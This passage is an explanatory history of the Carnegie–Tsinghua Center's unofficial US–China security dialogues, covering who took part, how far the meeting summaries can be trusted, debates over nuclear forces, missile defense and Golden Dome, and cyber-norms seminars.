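# The Carnegie–Tsinghua Center's unofficial US–China security dialogues

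## What were these dialogues, and who took part?

The Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy opened in Beijing in 2010 as a joint venture of Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its scholars worked on trade, energy and Chinese foreign policy as well as security. The security work included seminars and roundtables where American and Chinese specialists, sometimes joined by Russians, discussed nuclear weapons, missile defense, cyber operations and new military technology. Nobody at these meetings negotiated for a government. Most participants were academics, analysts or graduate students. A few were retired generals and ambassadors, and on at least two occasions a serving American official took part. The center posted short summaries of many sessions on its website, and these make up most of the public record.

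### The centre and its successor

The Carnegie Endowment (2010) announced the centre on 14 April 2010, under an agreement with Tsinghua's School of Humanities and Social Sciences. Carnegie modelled it on the Moscow office it had opened in 1994. The founding director, Paul Haenle, was a retired US Army officer who had handled China, Taiwan and Mongolia on the National Security Council staff from 2007 to 2009, under George W. Bush and then Barack Obama. He had also represented the White House at the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. In a 2016 newspaper interview with Catherine Wong, *Why veteran US diplomat Paul Haenle moved to China*, Haenle said that Carnegie's Douglas Paal approached him with the idea as he was leaving the White House. On the Tsinghua side, Yan Xuetong, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, chaired the management board, and Zhao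 Kejin, a specialist in American politics, became deputy director.

Tsinghua had considerable influence over the programme. Haenle (2015), in *A Reference Point for Internationalizing Chinese Think Tanks*, wrote that eleven of the centre's fourteen Beijing-based scholars were Chinese, and that its staff made sure the Tsinghua partners had an equal role in setting the agenda and approved of its activities. He added that the centre followed its Chinese scholars' guidance "to avoid and navigate sensitivities". He was writing for a Chinese website and had reason to stress the Chinese role. If his description is even roughly right, the centre scheduled topics that were acceptable to both institutions, so a topic's absence is weak evidence that participants thought it unimportant.

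The partnership in this form lasted about ten years. Carnegie's biographies of Yan, Zhao Kejin and a third Tsinghua scholar, Sun Xuefeng, all give June 2020 as the end of their posts at the centre. The Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists Haenle as director of "Carnegie China". According to a biography in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, he was based in Singapore while he held that post, and the organisation now has its office there. The Singapore centre seems to date from 2023. In December 2025 Carnegie China (2025) announced a new director, Damien Ma, an analyst of China's political economy, who also works from Singapore.

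Why the name changed is unclear. The annual report explains how the Russian government forced Carnegie to shut its Moscow office in April 2022, but it uses the China center's new name without explanation. The pandemic and worsening US–China relations are obvious possible reasons, but both are guesses. The dialogues continued under the new name. Carnegie China says it runs a regular series on bilateral issues with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank. The annual report also says that former officials take part in its US–China dialogues and that the findings go to both governments.

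### Official and unofficial tracks

Diplomats sort meetings like these by how official they are. Track 1 talks are between governments, while Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together academics, analysts and former officials. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials or military officers join the outside experts, usually in a private capacity. Usage varies, as Santoro (2022) points out in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, but the presence of serving officials is what usually distinguishes Track 1.5 from Track 2. The Pacific Forum CSIS's *9th China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue* (2015), which reports on a separate and longer-running series, describes a clear example of Track 1.5, with officials and officers among some 80 people attending in a private capacity. Such meetings are often off the record, so nobody may publicly attribute a remark to the person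 who made it.

In 2010 there was little official contact for these talks to supplement. China had cut off defense exchanges with the United States that January to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Santoro writes that the two governments had never held a dedicated dialogue on strategic nuclear issues, and that broader contacts between the two militaries were "notoriously unreliable". He leads the Pacific Forum, which co-runs one of the unofficial dialogues, so he has a stake in the argument that they fill a gap in official contact. But James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy specialist at Carnegie, reached a similar judgement in *The Dragon Dance* (2012), where he argued that Washington had largely failed to engage Beijing effectively on nuclear strategy.

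Unofficial nuclear talks between the United States and China had begun in the 2000s, before the centre joined the effort. Their sponsors hoped to improve each side's understanding of the other and to lay the groundwork for official talks. The centre could add a permanent base in Beijing, bilingual staff and access to Chinese graduate students.

It is not always clear whether the centre's own meetings were Track 1.5 or Track 2. In his 2015 article Haenle said that the centre organised "track 1.5/2 dialogues", but in the same sentence he listed the participants as experts, scholars and former policymakers, which describes Track 2. The event pages for the security meetings do not use the Track 1.5 label, so attendance is the only guide. Two sessions in 2012 come closest to Track 1.5. The Carnegie Endowment's *New Prospects* (2012) describes a September meeting between a panel of Chinese experts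 and Neile Miller, then deputy head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. A month earlier Christopher Painter, the State Department's cyber coordinator, had met Chinese scholars at the centre. In both cases the only known official was an American visitor, and the Chinese participants attended as experts. The sessions therefore gave Chinese scholars access to US officials without giving American scholars the same access to Chinese officials.

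### The seminar years, 2010 to 2013

Lora Saalman, an associate in Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program, ran the early security programme. She had come to Beijing on a Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship. According to the East-West Center's *Deterring the United States* (2021), she was the first American to earn a doctorate from Tsinghua's international relations department, and she did all her coursework in Chinese.

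Her first series, "Arms Control's Future", began on 11 May 2010, less than a month after the centre's launch. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Taboo, Ballistic Missile Defense, and Nuclear Security* (2010), it aimed to give China's next generation of arms control experts a place to present and debate research. Current and recent Tsinghua students spoke to an audience from Tsinghua and five other universities, including Beijing University and China Foreign Affairs University. They discussed three items on Washington's agenda that spring: a new Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy), a review of missile defense, and a summit on nuclear security. Saalman and Haenle, both on Carnegie's staff, were the only Americans listed, so the event was a seminar of Chinese students on American policy more than a dialogue between two countries.

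The third session, in November 2010, was closer to one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Arms Control and Security in Sino-U.S. Relations* (2010) opens with the break in defense exchanges and says that the centre invited young Chinese experts to engage informally with "U.S. attendees", whom it does not identify. One Chinese speaker worked for the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker. Another, Ding Xin, a doctoral candidate at Beijing University, asked how far American military reforms were aimed at China. The Americans replied that the United States routinely adjusts its forces for reasons unrelated to China, though Asia was one of several considerations. Which track the meeting belonged to depends on whether those Americans were students, embassy staff or visiting officers, and there is no way to tell.

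The centre ran a parallel Arms Control Seminar Series for established experts. The Painter and Miller visits were its twelfth and thirteenth sessions. A Strategic Stability Seminar Series examined the conditions under which neither side has a strong reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. At its third session, in February 2012, Acton met Chinese and Russian experts to discuss American plans for non-nuclear weapons able to hit any target on earth within an hour. The Carnegie Endowment's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Strategic Stability* (2012) describes this session.

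Many of these sessions were not bilateral. Saalman ran companion series on Russia and South Asia, and in July 2011, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Chain* (2011), she led a session for a group of Chinese graduate students on the links between the American, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani arsenals. The numbering of the series exaggerates how many events took place, because one event could count in several series. When graduate students from the Monterey Institute in California came in March 2012, the Carnegie Endowment's *China and Russia* (2012) listed the meeting as both the fourth "Arms Control's Future" event and the first of "China and Russia's Future". A single session on Sino-Russian relations, apparently in mid-2013, was the last in four series, two for what the centre called senior experts and two for "rising" ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's Views on Prompt Global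 Strike* (2013) shows that Saalman had become a nonresident associate by that November, and the numbered seminars seem to have ended when she stopped being resident.

### The March 2011 roundtable

Haenle chaired the more conventional policy roundtables himself. The best documented took place on 15 March 2011, two months before that year's Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the cabinet-level Track 1 meeting between the two governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Relations Prior to the Strategic & Economic Dialogue Meeting* (2011) names five speakers on the American side, all from Carnegie, including its president, Jessica Mathews. It also names four Chinese participants, three of whom taught at Tsinghua. The fourth, the energy specialist Zha Daojiong, taught at Peking University. None of the nine was a serving official, so this was a Track 2 meeting, and all but Zha came from the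 center's two namesake institutions.

Much of the discussion was about economics, including Chinese growth, coal imports, and Chinese oil companies' access to the American market. Li Bin, a Tsinghua arms control expert, blamed American export controls for fluctuations in US sales to China. Paal answered that legislators struggle to regulate technology that develops so fast.

The exchange most relevant to the dialogues was between Paal and Yan. They agreed that friction was natural as China's power approached America's. Paal thought mistrust was a key constraint on the relationship, and traced it to cultural and institutional differences, such as those between the two militaries. Yan said mistrust might have been a problem in the 1990s but no longer was, and that policymakers should look for solutions both sides could accept instead of trying to overcome it. This was an awkward position for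 Yan, who was president of the centre's management board, because both institutions had presented the venture at its launch as a way to improve mutual understanding. If Yan was right, a dialogue could be useful without increasing trust, provided it produced a workable deal on a particular issue.

Yan also doubted the value of wider contact between the two societies, which Zhao Kejin had praised. Yan thought that policymakers, not public opinion, determine foreign policy. By that reasoning, the benefit of a Track 2 meeting depends almost entirely on whether anyone in government hears about it.

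### Later roundtables, and who paid

The centre's security events were more scattered between Saalman's departure and the middle of the decade. In October 2012 Haenle had already hosted Charles Boyd, a retired American four-star general, for a discussion of military cooperation, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China-U.S. Security Relations* (2012). A larger conference, the Carnegie–Tsinghua Global Dialogue, began in December 2013 and covered security alongside Middle Eastern energy and Central Asia.

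Tong Zhao, a fellow in Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program who worked at the centre, then took over as the regular moderator. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Stability Among Asia's Major Powers* (2015) lists him in July 2015, and he appears again at a cyber roundtable the following June. His most frequent partner was Li Bin, the Tsinghua professor from the 2011 roundtable. Li, a physicist, founded Tsinghua's arms control programme and had earlier headed the arms control division of a Chinese institute of applied physics. By the time of the cyber roundtable he was also a senior fellow at Carnegie. Because he held posts at both host institutions, Li cannot easily be counted as a member of either an American or a Chinese delegation, and the same was true of several other regulars.

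The guests of this period were more senior than the students of 2010. Li and Zhao presented their report on Chinese nuclear thinking in October 2016. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) lists among the discussants Sha Zukang, a former Chinese disarmament ambassador, and Yao Yunzhu, a recently retired major general from the Academy of Military Science. Sha had left office and Yao had left the military, so the event still counts as Track 2. The balance of nationalities had not changed much, though. The Carnegie Endowment's *Strategic Stability in the Asia-Pacific* (2017) describes a panel in a Beijing hotel that June on American nuclear policy and its effects on Japan and South Korea. Zhao moderated, three of the four panellists were Chinese, and the fourth was Saalman. One of the three was Wu Riqiang, who had spoken on missile defense as a doctoral candidate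 at the first seminar.

Little is known about who funded the dialogues. Saalman's Stanton fellowship supported her research, and the Norwegian embassy in Beijing supported the first Global Dialogue, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie-Tsinghua Global Dialogue* (2013) acknowledges. The pages for the 2010 seminars and the March 2011 roundtable list no sponsor.

### How far to trust the summaries

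The centre's meeting summaries follow a standard format. An opening paragraph gives the topic and usually the main speakers, then bullet points under a few themed headings paraphrase who argued what. There is no transcript, and nothing shows who wrote the summary or whether the speakers checked it. The summaries contain small errors. For example, the missile company's researcher appears under two different names on the same page.

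Whether participants were named varied from one meeting to the next. In 2010 the Chinese students spoke under their own names, while the visiting Americans stayed anonymous. By April 2012 the Chinese participants were anonymous. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) names the Russian arms control expert Alexei Arbatov in its account of a session with him but attributes the replies to "one of the Chinese experts" or "another". The account still records the Chinese experts' disagreement over whether culture or hard realism keeps China from being more open about its arsenal, rather than presenting a single official line.

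This anonymity makes the participants impossible to count. The Carnegie Endowment summary of the closing session of 2013 attributes one point after another to "a Chinese expert", and the reader cannot tell whether this is one person or several. The summary also refers to "a U.S. expert" as "she". This is very probably Saalman, who was both speaker and moderator and is the only American named. When the summary reports that "Chinese and U.S. experts agreed" on a conclusion, the only American who agreed may therefore be Saalman, the organiser.

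Outside checks on what participants said are rare, but one exists for a two-day workshop on strategic stability at the centre in April 2012, because a Russian participant put his own talk online. In *Strategic Conventional Weapons and Stability*, Miasnikov (2012) argued that a common definition of strategic stability might be impossible to reach, and that countries would cut their arsenals only if they were confident that their remaining forces could survive an attack. His text gives his full argument, whereas most of what Chinese and American participants said at the dialogues is recorded only in a paraphrased sentence or two by an unnamed writer. Such a paraphrase is decent evidence that somebody voiced a view, but it doesn't reliably show how many others shared it or whether it reflected government policy.

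## What was said about nuclear weapons and missile defense?

Chinese participants in the nuclear meetings repeatedly raised the concern that the United States might destroy most of China's nuclear missiles in a first strike and then shoot down the few that China launched in reply. China would then have no second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The Americans who replied tended to say that the weapons in question had other targets or could do less than the Chinese feared.

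### The seminars of 2010 and 2012

At the first seminar in May 2010, Wu Riqiang, then a doctoral candidate at Tsinghua, argued that the Pentagon's new missile defense review blurred the line between regional and strategic defenses by planning systems that could be moved and expanded. Regional defenses protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, while strategic defenses protect the American homeland from long-range ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Wu thought Washington was citing China's conventional missiles to justify regional systems that it would then use as a stepping stone to strategic ones. He feared, for example, that the SM-3 Block IIA interceptor could threaten China's Julang-2 submarine-launched missile.

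Saalman asked whether the Obama administration differed from its predecessor on missile defense. Wu replied that the programme was more likely to keep growing under Obama because he was better received abroad, so fewer governments would oppose it. No one in the summary disputes this, and the disagreement that day was about the "nuclear taboo", the moral aversion to using nuclear weapons. Dai Ying, another doctoral candidate, emphasised the media and public opinion, while a fellow student gave more weight to technology and the scientific community.

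In November 2010, participants discussed extended deterrence, the American promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Tsinghua doctoral candidate He Yun thought the promise was credible when an ally's survival was at stake, but less so when it covered small conflicts, as US policy did at the time. In He Yun's view, some people in Japan and the United States might invoke the promise in territorial disputes, and allies would be disappointed when Washington did not intervene. He Yun also warned that allies might want the United States to keep particular nuclear weapons in the region, or to keep its large numerical lead over China, and that either would block further disarmament.

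The Carnegie-Tsinghua Center's summary contains no American reply to this argument. The US attendees did answer a researcher from the state missile company, who asked how American naval changes in East Asia would affect China. They said the changes were not a new trend and simply showed the region that the United States was still present. Wang Haibin, a Tsinghua specialist in public policy, said many Chinese experts believed that Washington had backed nuclear cooperation with India to contain China. He thought the better explanation was that since 2001 Washington had worried more about nuclear terrorism than about states trading nuclear technology.

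Conventional prompt global strike, the American programme for non-nuclear weapons that can hit targets anywhere in the world within an hour, raised a different danger, because such weapons might destroy Chinese missiles without the United States using nuclear weapons. Students at the first seminar had already objected that no taboo restrains the use of these weapons, so a government might use them more readily than nuclear ones. The Carnegie-Tsinghua Center lists twelve discussants for Acton's session in February 2012, all with Chinese names, and does not name the Russian participants.

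Acton explained that the George W. Bush administration had planned to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles. Congress refused to fund this because China or Russia might mistake such a missile for a nuclear one and respond in kind. The Obama administration preferred boost-glide weapons, which are rocket-launched gliders whose flight path looks different from a Trident's. Acton thought that any deployment was years away and would be small. He also thought that the goal of striking anywhere in the world within an hour was largely aspirational, and that the technology was further along than any doctrine for using it.

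The Chinese and Russian participants suspected that the weapons were aimed mainly at their own countries. Acton said the likely targets in China were conventional systems such as the DF-21D anti-ship missile. He added that the programme did nothing to solve the problem of finding mobile launchers. A Chinese participant answered that weapons bought to hit conventional systems could still attack nuclear infrastructure. This objection is hard to dismiss because it concerns the weapons' capabilities, while Acton's reassurance was partly about Washington's intentions. The two sides came closest on inspections. When a Chinese expert asked whether other countries could verify that the missiles carried no nuclear warheads, Acton said such a scheme was feasible and made sense.

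### Why a small force fears interceptors

A hypothetical example shows how missile defense and a first strike work together. Suppose ten Chinese warheads survive an American attack, and the United States has 40 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of hitting its target. It can fire four at each warhead. The chance that all four miss is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, so the defense has a 93.75% chance of stopping each warhead. Its chance of stopping all ten is 0.9375¹⁰, or about 52%, which is the chance that the United States suffers no retaliation. If 100 warheads had survived, the same interceptors would have stopped only 20 on average.

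If each of the ten warheads travels with four decoys that radar cannot tell apart from it, the defense faces 50 objects and can fire one interceptor at each of 40 of them. Each warhead has an 80% chance of being fired at and, if it is, a 50% chance of being destroyed, so the defense has a 40% chance of stopping it. On average, six of the ten warheads get through, and the chance of stopping all ten falls below one in 10,000. A radar that could pick out the real warheads would restore the first result, so better American radar could matter as much to China as more interceptors.

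The example assumes the shots are independent. In practice, a flaw common to all the interceptors could make all four shots at a warhead miss, so 93.75% overstates the chance of intercepting it.

### The panels of 2018 and 2019

The main technical dispute at an off-the-record panel in Beijing in July 2018 was about radar. Tong Zhao moderated, and the panellists were Li Bin, Saalman, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, and Wu Riqiang, by then an associate professor at Renmin University. The United States had recently deployed THAAD, a regional missile defense system with a powerful radar, in South Korea.

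The Carnegie Endowment's *Developments in U.S. Missile Defense Policy and Their Regional Impact* (2018) records the disagreement without naming the speakers. Some participants argued that American facilities in Japan or South Korea with new long-range discrimination radar could track Chinese military activity and severely damage China's ability to retaliate. Others said that experts should consider only the capabilities the United States had confirmed, and that the radars' short range would leave bases in western China out of reach. Some also thought that decoys largely cancelled the American technical advantage. But decoys work only while radar cannot distinguish them from warheads, so even participants who trusted decoys had reason to pay attention to the radars.

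Participants were also sceptical about official motives. Some said that the United States would not discuss slowing the competition while it held the technological lead. Others said that China was not seeking de-escalation either, and sometimes used missile defense talks as political cover to avoid more contentious subjects. This criticism of China would be much more surprising from one of the three Chinese panellists than from Saalman. The panel could not identify a concrete step that either government might take. It blamed double standards, since each government wanted the other to stop building missile defenses while it continued with its own.

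In July 2019 Zhao and Li presented their research on the dispute to another off-the-record panel. The discussants were Fan Jishe of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Duan Zhanyuan of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and Zhang Hongyu, who taught at the University of North Carolina at Wilmington. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Defense and U.S.-China Strategic Stability* (2019), the panellists agreed that American aims were ambiguous. Washington named North Korea and Iran as the threats, but systems that covered North Korea might also cover northeast China, and they could stop conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. The panellists differed more over how China should respond. One wanted it to keep pace with new defensive technology, and another said it needed alliances in the region.

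The summary of this meeting contains several errors. It dates the US National Security Strategy that called China a rival to 2007 instead of 2017, and the Nuclear Posture Review to 2019 instead of 2018. It also lists the SM-3, an American interceptor, among China's missiles. The first error matters most because it would lead readers to place Washington's open turn to rivalry with China ten years too early, under George W. Bush.

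### Tong Zhao's 2020 report

The research discussed in 2019 covered American ambiguities, Chinese threat perceptions and Chinese countermeasures. The same subjects make up the three parts of *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, a long report published in June 2020. In it, Tong Zhao (2020) argued that both governments sincerely saw their own actions as defensive, and that each misread the other partly because both left important matters unclear. He drew on Chinese military journals and private conversations as well as published American work, so his arguments are much fuller than those in the meeting summaries.

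His first set of ambiguities concerns what China fears. In the mid-1980s China had about 240 nuclear weapons, compared with more than 23,000 American and 39,000 Soviet ones, and its leaders apparently thought that was enough. By 2020 it had about 320, many of them far more advanced, while the American arsenal had shrunk to about 3,800. Yet Chinese experts seemed no less worried. Missile defense may explain part of this, but so may better American surveillance, worse relations, or China's higher standards as a rising power. Beijing also hasn't indicated how many warheads must reach the United States to deter an attack. Chinese scholars have variously suggested one, at least ten, or far more.

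Zhao also noticed that Chinese experts focus on all-out retaliation after a massive American strike, although interceptors matter more against limited retaliation. In the invented example, if Beijing fired two of its ten warheads, the defense could aim 20 interceptors at each, and the chance that either got through would be about two in a million. Effective defenses could therefore push China toward firing everything at once, which would be dangerous for the United States too.

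The second set of ambiguities concerns American aims. The United States officially maintained that its homeland defenses protected against North Korea and Iran, and that it relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. The size of the system supported this. The United States had 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California and appeared to plan to fire four at each incoming missile, so it had enough to engage eleven missiles. North Korea had about ten that could reach the United States.

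But the same figures alarmed Chinese analysts. China had about 68 launchers for intercontinental missiles able to reach the United States, and a first strike might leave it with no more than North Korea's whole force. China's missiles would also fly along paths similar to those of North Korea's. American officials had long answered that China's missiles carried more sophisticated decoys. Zhao thought this reassurance would weaken as North Korea improved its missiles and American engineers designed defenses to match.

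Zhao's findings give some support to Wu's 2010 argument. In the 1990s, American and Russian negotiators tried to distinguish regional from strategic interceptors by their speed when their fuel runs out. They reached some agreement on interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second and agreed that those faster than 7 were strategic, but they could not agree on the speeds in between. The SM-3 Block IIA, the interceptor Wu had named, falls in that disputed range, reportedly reaching about 5 kilometres per second.

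On THAAD's radar, Zhao mostly agreed with the sceptics of the 2018 panel. Some Chinese experts had calculated that the radar in South Korea could observe Chinese missiles releasing their warheads and decoys and pass the information to interceptors in Alaska. Zhao replied that telling warheads from decoys requires very high sensitivity and resolution, and that he knew of no evidence that this radar had them. The curvature of the earth also prevents the radar from monitoring aircraft over most of China, contrary to other critics' claims. But he expected larger networks of radars and satellites to make regional interceptors more useful against long-range missiles.

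The third set concerns China's response. Chinese specialists advocate "system penetration", which means attacking every part of a missile defense system, including its satellites, radars and communications, as well as building missiles that can evade it. It is uncertain whether the government has adopted this approach. American observers could see such a program as preparation for a much wider military contest. It could also cause misunderstandings. For example, Taiwan operates a large American-made radar that can detect Chinese conventional missiles but may also contribute to American warning of a nuclear attack. If China destroyed it during a war over Taiwan, the United States might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

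Zhao considered treaty limits on interceptors unrealistic, so he proposed more modest steps. He said China should decide, privately if necessary, how many warheads it needs to deliver, and explain the role of its regional nuclear missiles. The United States should consider promising not to use nuclear weapons first, or reaching a private understanding with China on this, and should study whether it can separate defenses against North Korea from those that affect China. He also proposed that experts from both countries jointly assess North Korea's missiles and conduct technical research from open sources before their leaders take fixed positions.

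The no-first-use proposal addresses the underlying problem, because missile defense threatens China's deterrent mainly in combination with an American first strike. But Chinese analysts who don't believe Washington's assurances about missile defense might not believe a no-first-use pledge either. Zhao answered that even a declaration would help, because China makes the same pledge and has long urged others to do so. The joint technical work requires less trust and could settle disputes like the 2018 argument over radar range.

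### Different nuclear concepts

Even if Chinese and American experts agreed on technical questions, a deeper difference would remain, which Li Bin and Tong Zhao had described in their 2016 report on Chinese nuclear thinking. According to the Carnegie Endowment's announcement of the Washington launch, they held that Chinese experts use different terms from their American counterparts and work from a contrasting security paradigm, or set of assumptions about what makes a country secure. On this account, two experts can agree on a radar's range and still disagree about whether it is threatening.

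In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Tong Zhao explains that Chinese analysts usually judge how aggressive a state's nuclear strategy is by whether the state uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it tries to win a nuclear war. American policy looks aggressive to them on both counts, because the United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances and values "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm that an enemy's retaliation could do. American strategists regard damage limitation as common sense and deny that they seek to fight nuclear wars. They worry that China, facing defeat in a conventional war, would threaten to use nuclear weapons despite its no-first-use pledge.

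These tests help explain the earlier meetings. He Yun's 2010 complaint about the breadth of extended deterrence falls under the first, and missile defense under the second, because it limits the damage from retaliation whatever its designers intend.

### Golden Dome

The official American case became harder to defend in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a much larger homeland missile defense, later named Golden Dome. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump’s Misguided “Golden Dome” Gambit* (2025), the order broke with longstanding policy by seeking to defend against attacks from nuclear adversaries, which include Russia and China. The association campaigns for arms control and opposes the plan, but the order's wording supports this reading.

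The Pentagon has since described a narrower first step. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its priority was defense against "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the national leadership. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he expects to complete a first stage by 2028 with existing technology and a second by 2035 with newer systems. He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to carry out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027, but a second round of funding from Congress looks unlikely.

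Chinese specialists raised the Golden Dome plan at a Track 2 dialogue in July 2025, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a Harvard project and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences ran without Carnegie. Peach (2026) writes in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* that many of them feared space-based interceptors could also destroy satellites. American participants conceded that Golden Dome might be destabilising, but said it would be slow and expensive and was unlikely to work before Trump left office. This reply resembles Acton's in 2012 and has the same weakness. China builds missiles to last for decades, so its planners have to consider what the United States may deploy later.

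American analysts disagree about the plan too. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends it as a reasonable extension of decades of work and argues that China and Russia are building similar defenses. In *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome*, Panda (2026) argues that a shield over the whole country would make nuclear war more likely, and proposes protecting selected areas instead. Zhao made a related point in 2020, arguing that if the United States defended only a few key sites, China could still retaliate against many others.

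China's own programmes have meanwhile become a greater concern for Washington. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, nearly twice the figure Zhao used six years earlier, with more in production. In October 2026 China reportedly fired a satellite-based weapon at a missile launched from Earth, according to Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, though it is unclear whether the test succeeded. The test is in tension with Beijing's long campaign to ban weapons in space.

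Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but Lotz (2026) reports in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that they did not agree to any arms reductions or a timetable for negotiations. Beijing objects to a three-way treaty while the American and Russian arsenals are much larger than its own. It has also joined Moscow in condemning Golden Dome. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, told Averre (2026) in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that she expects China and Russia to raise Golden Dome in any future talks.

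## What was said about cyber operations and new technology?

The centre held a seminar on cybersecurity with Christopher Painter of the State Department on 30 August 2012. Saalman moderated. The four Chinese speakers were academics and researchers, two of them from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Cybersecurity and Sino-U.S. Relations* (2012) attributes remarks only to "one U.S. expert" or "a Chinese scholar". It calls the American expert "he", and Painter was the only man among the American speakers, so most of the American remarks are probably his, although the audience may have included other Americans.

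### The 2012 seminar

The two sides agreed that attribution, or working out who is behind an attack, was a central difficulty. An American participant pointed out that one person with no ties to any government can do far-reaching damage. A Chinese scholar worried that a third party could provoke a conflict between two countries if one mistook the third party's activity for the other government's. He wanted better technology for tracing attacks and better laws for prosecuting them.

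One of the Chinese experts considered American policy on retaliation reckless because it can be unclear who launched a cyber attack. He cited two American cyber strategy documents from 2011, and doubted that deterrence could work in cyberspace at all. He thought it was dangerous to answer a "perceived" cyber attack with a military one. A government that misidentifies its attacker could bomb the wrong country. A defender of the policy could have replied that an attacker has less to fear if the worst possible response is another cyber attack, but the summary contains no American reply.

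Several Chinese experts favoured a legal solution, with agreed definitions of "cyber attack" and "cyber war", new or existing UN conventions, and a framework for a treaty between the two countries. One argued that law was the best deterrent until technology could identify attackers, but a treaty is hard to enforce against a violator nobody can identify. The Americans preferred shared norms and practical transparency, such as exchanging contact points, publishing doctrines and rehearsing crises together in tabletop exercises. A Chinese scholar thought Track 2 talks could help build such norms from below.

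Chinese participants considered mistrust a major obstacle and traced it to differences in values, ideology and language. One cited the dispute over Google's operations in China. He expected cyber relations to improve if the wider relationship did, which implies that a cyber dialogue could achieve little by itself. Several of his colleagues complained that Washington criticised China instead of trying to persuade it. One proposed joint cybersecurity centres where technical staff could share good practice, modelled on existing nuclear security centres.

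The participants also disagreed about what cybersecurity covers. One Chinese participant asked where propaganda fitted in, and another lamented the use of the web to stir up unrest. An American answered that the internet was valuable as a marketplace of ideas. Both sides worried about attacks on infrastructure, and a Chinese participant said that all countries had similar weaknesses in transport, water and electricity.

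### Rules for cyberspace, 2016

Official contact on cyber issues had been unsteady since the Painter seminar. The two governments set up a working group in 2013, but China suspended it in 2014 after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2015, the governments agreed to form a new group of officials, which first met in May 2016. The centre held two discussions of cyber rules in May and June that year.

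The first, on 31 May, returned to what the rules should cover. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Establishing Cybernorms* (2016), panellists said that Western governments worried mainly about the security of data and networks, while China worried more about the effect of online content on society, which they linked to Beijing's concern with social stability at home. They also said that Western support for free expression and China's opposition to outside interference shaped what each side wanted, so cyber rules were not a purely technical matter.

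Speakers said China and Western countries also differ over who should make the rules. In China that authority belongs to the state alone, whereas Western countries also involve companies and civil society. China therefore prefers negotiations among governments, ideally through the UN. The panellists favoured a multilateral mechanism and warned that too many separate forums would make agreement harder.

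The event's subtitle referred to "Chinese and Western perspectives", but three of the four panellists worked at Chinese institutions. The fourth was Charles Clover, the Beijing correspondent of the *Financial Times*, and Zhao Kejin moderated. No American official or scholar was on the panel to say whether it had described Washington's motives correctly.

The second discussion, on 27 June, dealt with international law. Tong Zhao moderated, and the panellists were Li Bin, Tim Maurer of Carnegie, and Tang Lan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. In 2013 a group of government-appointed experts at the UN had affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ensuring Strategic Stability and Prosperity in Cyberspace* (2016) reports that the panellists complained that the experts had left unclear how it applies. Some cyber operations do more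 harm than economic sanctions but less than conventional war, and without agreed rules for them a state-sponsored attack could escalate.

A 2015 UN report also said that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. In principle, this would ease the attribution problem, because a government would have duties even when private hackers were responsible. But the victim would still have to show what the government knew, because the rule covers only what a state knowingly allows. The panellists also saw little agreement on how countries should work together to stop independent hackers.

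The panel treated the US–China commitment of September 2015 as a step toward applying the law. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a mutual commitment not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property. The commitment was aimed at commercial theft and left the two governments free to spy on each other's armed forces.

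### How spying could look like an attack

Such spying is most dangerous when it targets nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to receive warning and to order or withhold nuclear use. Perkovich and his co-authors studied this danger in a project that the Carnegie Endowment ran with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The project was separate from the centre's own dialogues, though people from the centre contributed.

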